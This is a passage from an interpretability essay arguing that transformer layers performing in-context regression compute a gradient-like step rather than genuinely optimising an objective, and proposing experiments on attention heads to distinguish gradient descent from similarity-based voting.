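The layer computes one weighted sum. It does not search, because it neither tries alternatives nor checks whether the loss has gone down. A system that searched for a lower loss would shorten its step on very large inputs, but the trained regression layer overshoots on them.

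The layer also doesn't need a representation of the loss. Its first step from zero is consistent with both the squared error and a linear loss, so the step gives no reason to attribute one objective to the layer rather than the other. It would be more reasonable to call a deep or looped transformer an optimiser if it adjusted its steps to the remaining error.

The in-context loss measures error on the prompt's own examples and does not depend on what happens outside the prompt. In the regression experiments, training produced the optimisation step because lowering this loss improves the prediction for the query. On unusual data, a good fit to the examples may give a bad prediction, but this is an ordinary failure to generalise. To show that a model has an objective in the sense that matters for safety, we would need evidence that it chooses among different actions to achieve the same result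 in new situations.

Kaneko and Baldwin's setting comes somewhat closer, because each prompt contains scores and asks for a better output, and they repeat this for ten rounds. However, they supply the scores and the repetition from outside the model. They state that their result does not establish that in-context learning optimises an explicit objective.

### What to look for in a real head

A researcher who suspects that an attention head takes part in a gradient step can begin with its scores. Depending on the construction, the scores should vary with either each example's similarity to the query or the current classifier's error on that example. Changing a sentence's class while keeping its label, as Gao and Gao did, reveals a dependence on similarity. To test for a dependence on error, the researcher could keep the example fixed and change the rest of the prompt so that the model predicts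 something different for it.

Each example's contribution to the output is even more informative, because after the first step it should depend on the error if the head performs gradient descent, but not if it takes a vote. An experiment could place the same labelled sentence after examples that make its label expected, and then after examples that make it surprising, while keeping the total number of examples and the recency of each label constant. If the head's output changes in proportion to the error, a vote based on similarity cannot explain it.

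The suppressing heads in Gao and Gao's circuit, which lower the probability of a label, respond to recency. They serve a different purpose from the negative heads in He and colleagues' regression layers, which are paired with positive heads and favour examples unlike the query. A head that lowers a label's probability is therefore not necessarily the negative half of such a pair.

A test of the candidate step should also compare it with other algorithms on the same prompts. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), which studies sequences from hidden Markov models, includes ridge regression and online gradient descent on two losses among its comparison methods. The controls should include randomly chosen heads from the same layers and a network with random weights, since Deutch and Magar showed that such a network can score well. If a later layer seems to continue the optimisation,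 activation patching can test whether it uses the stored predictions.
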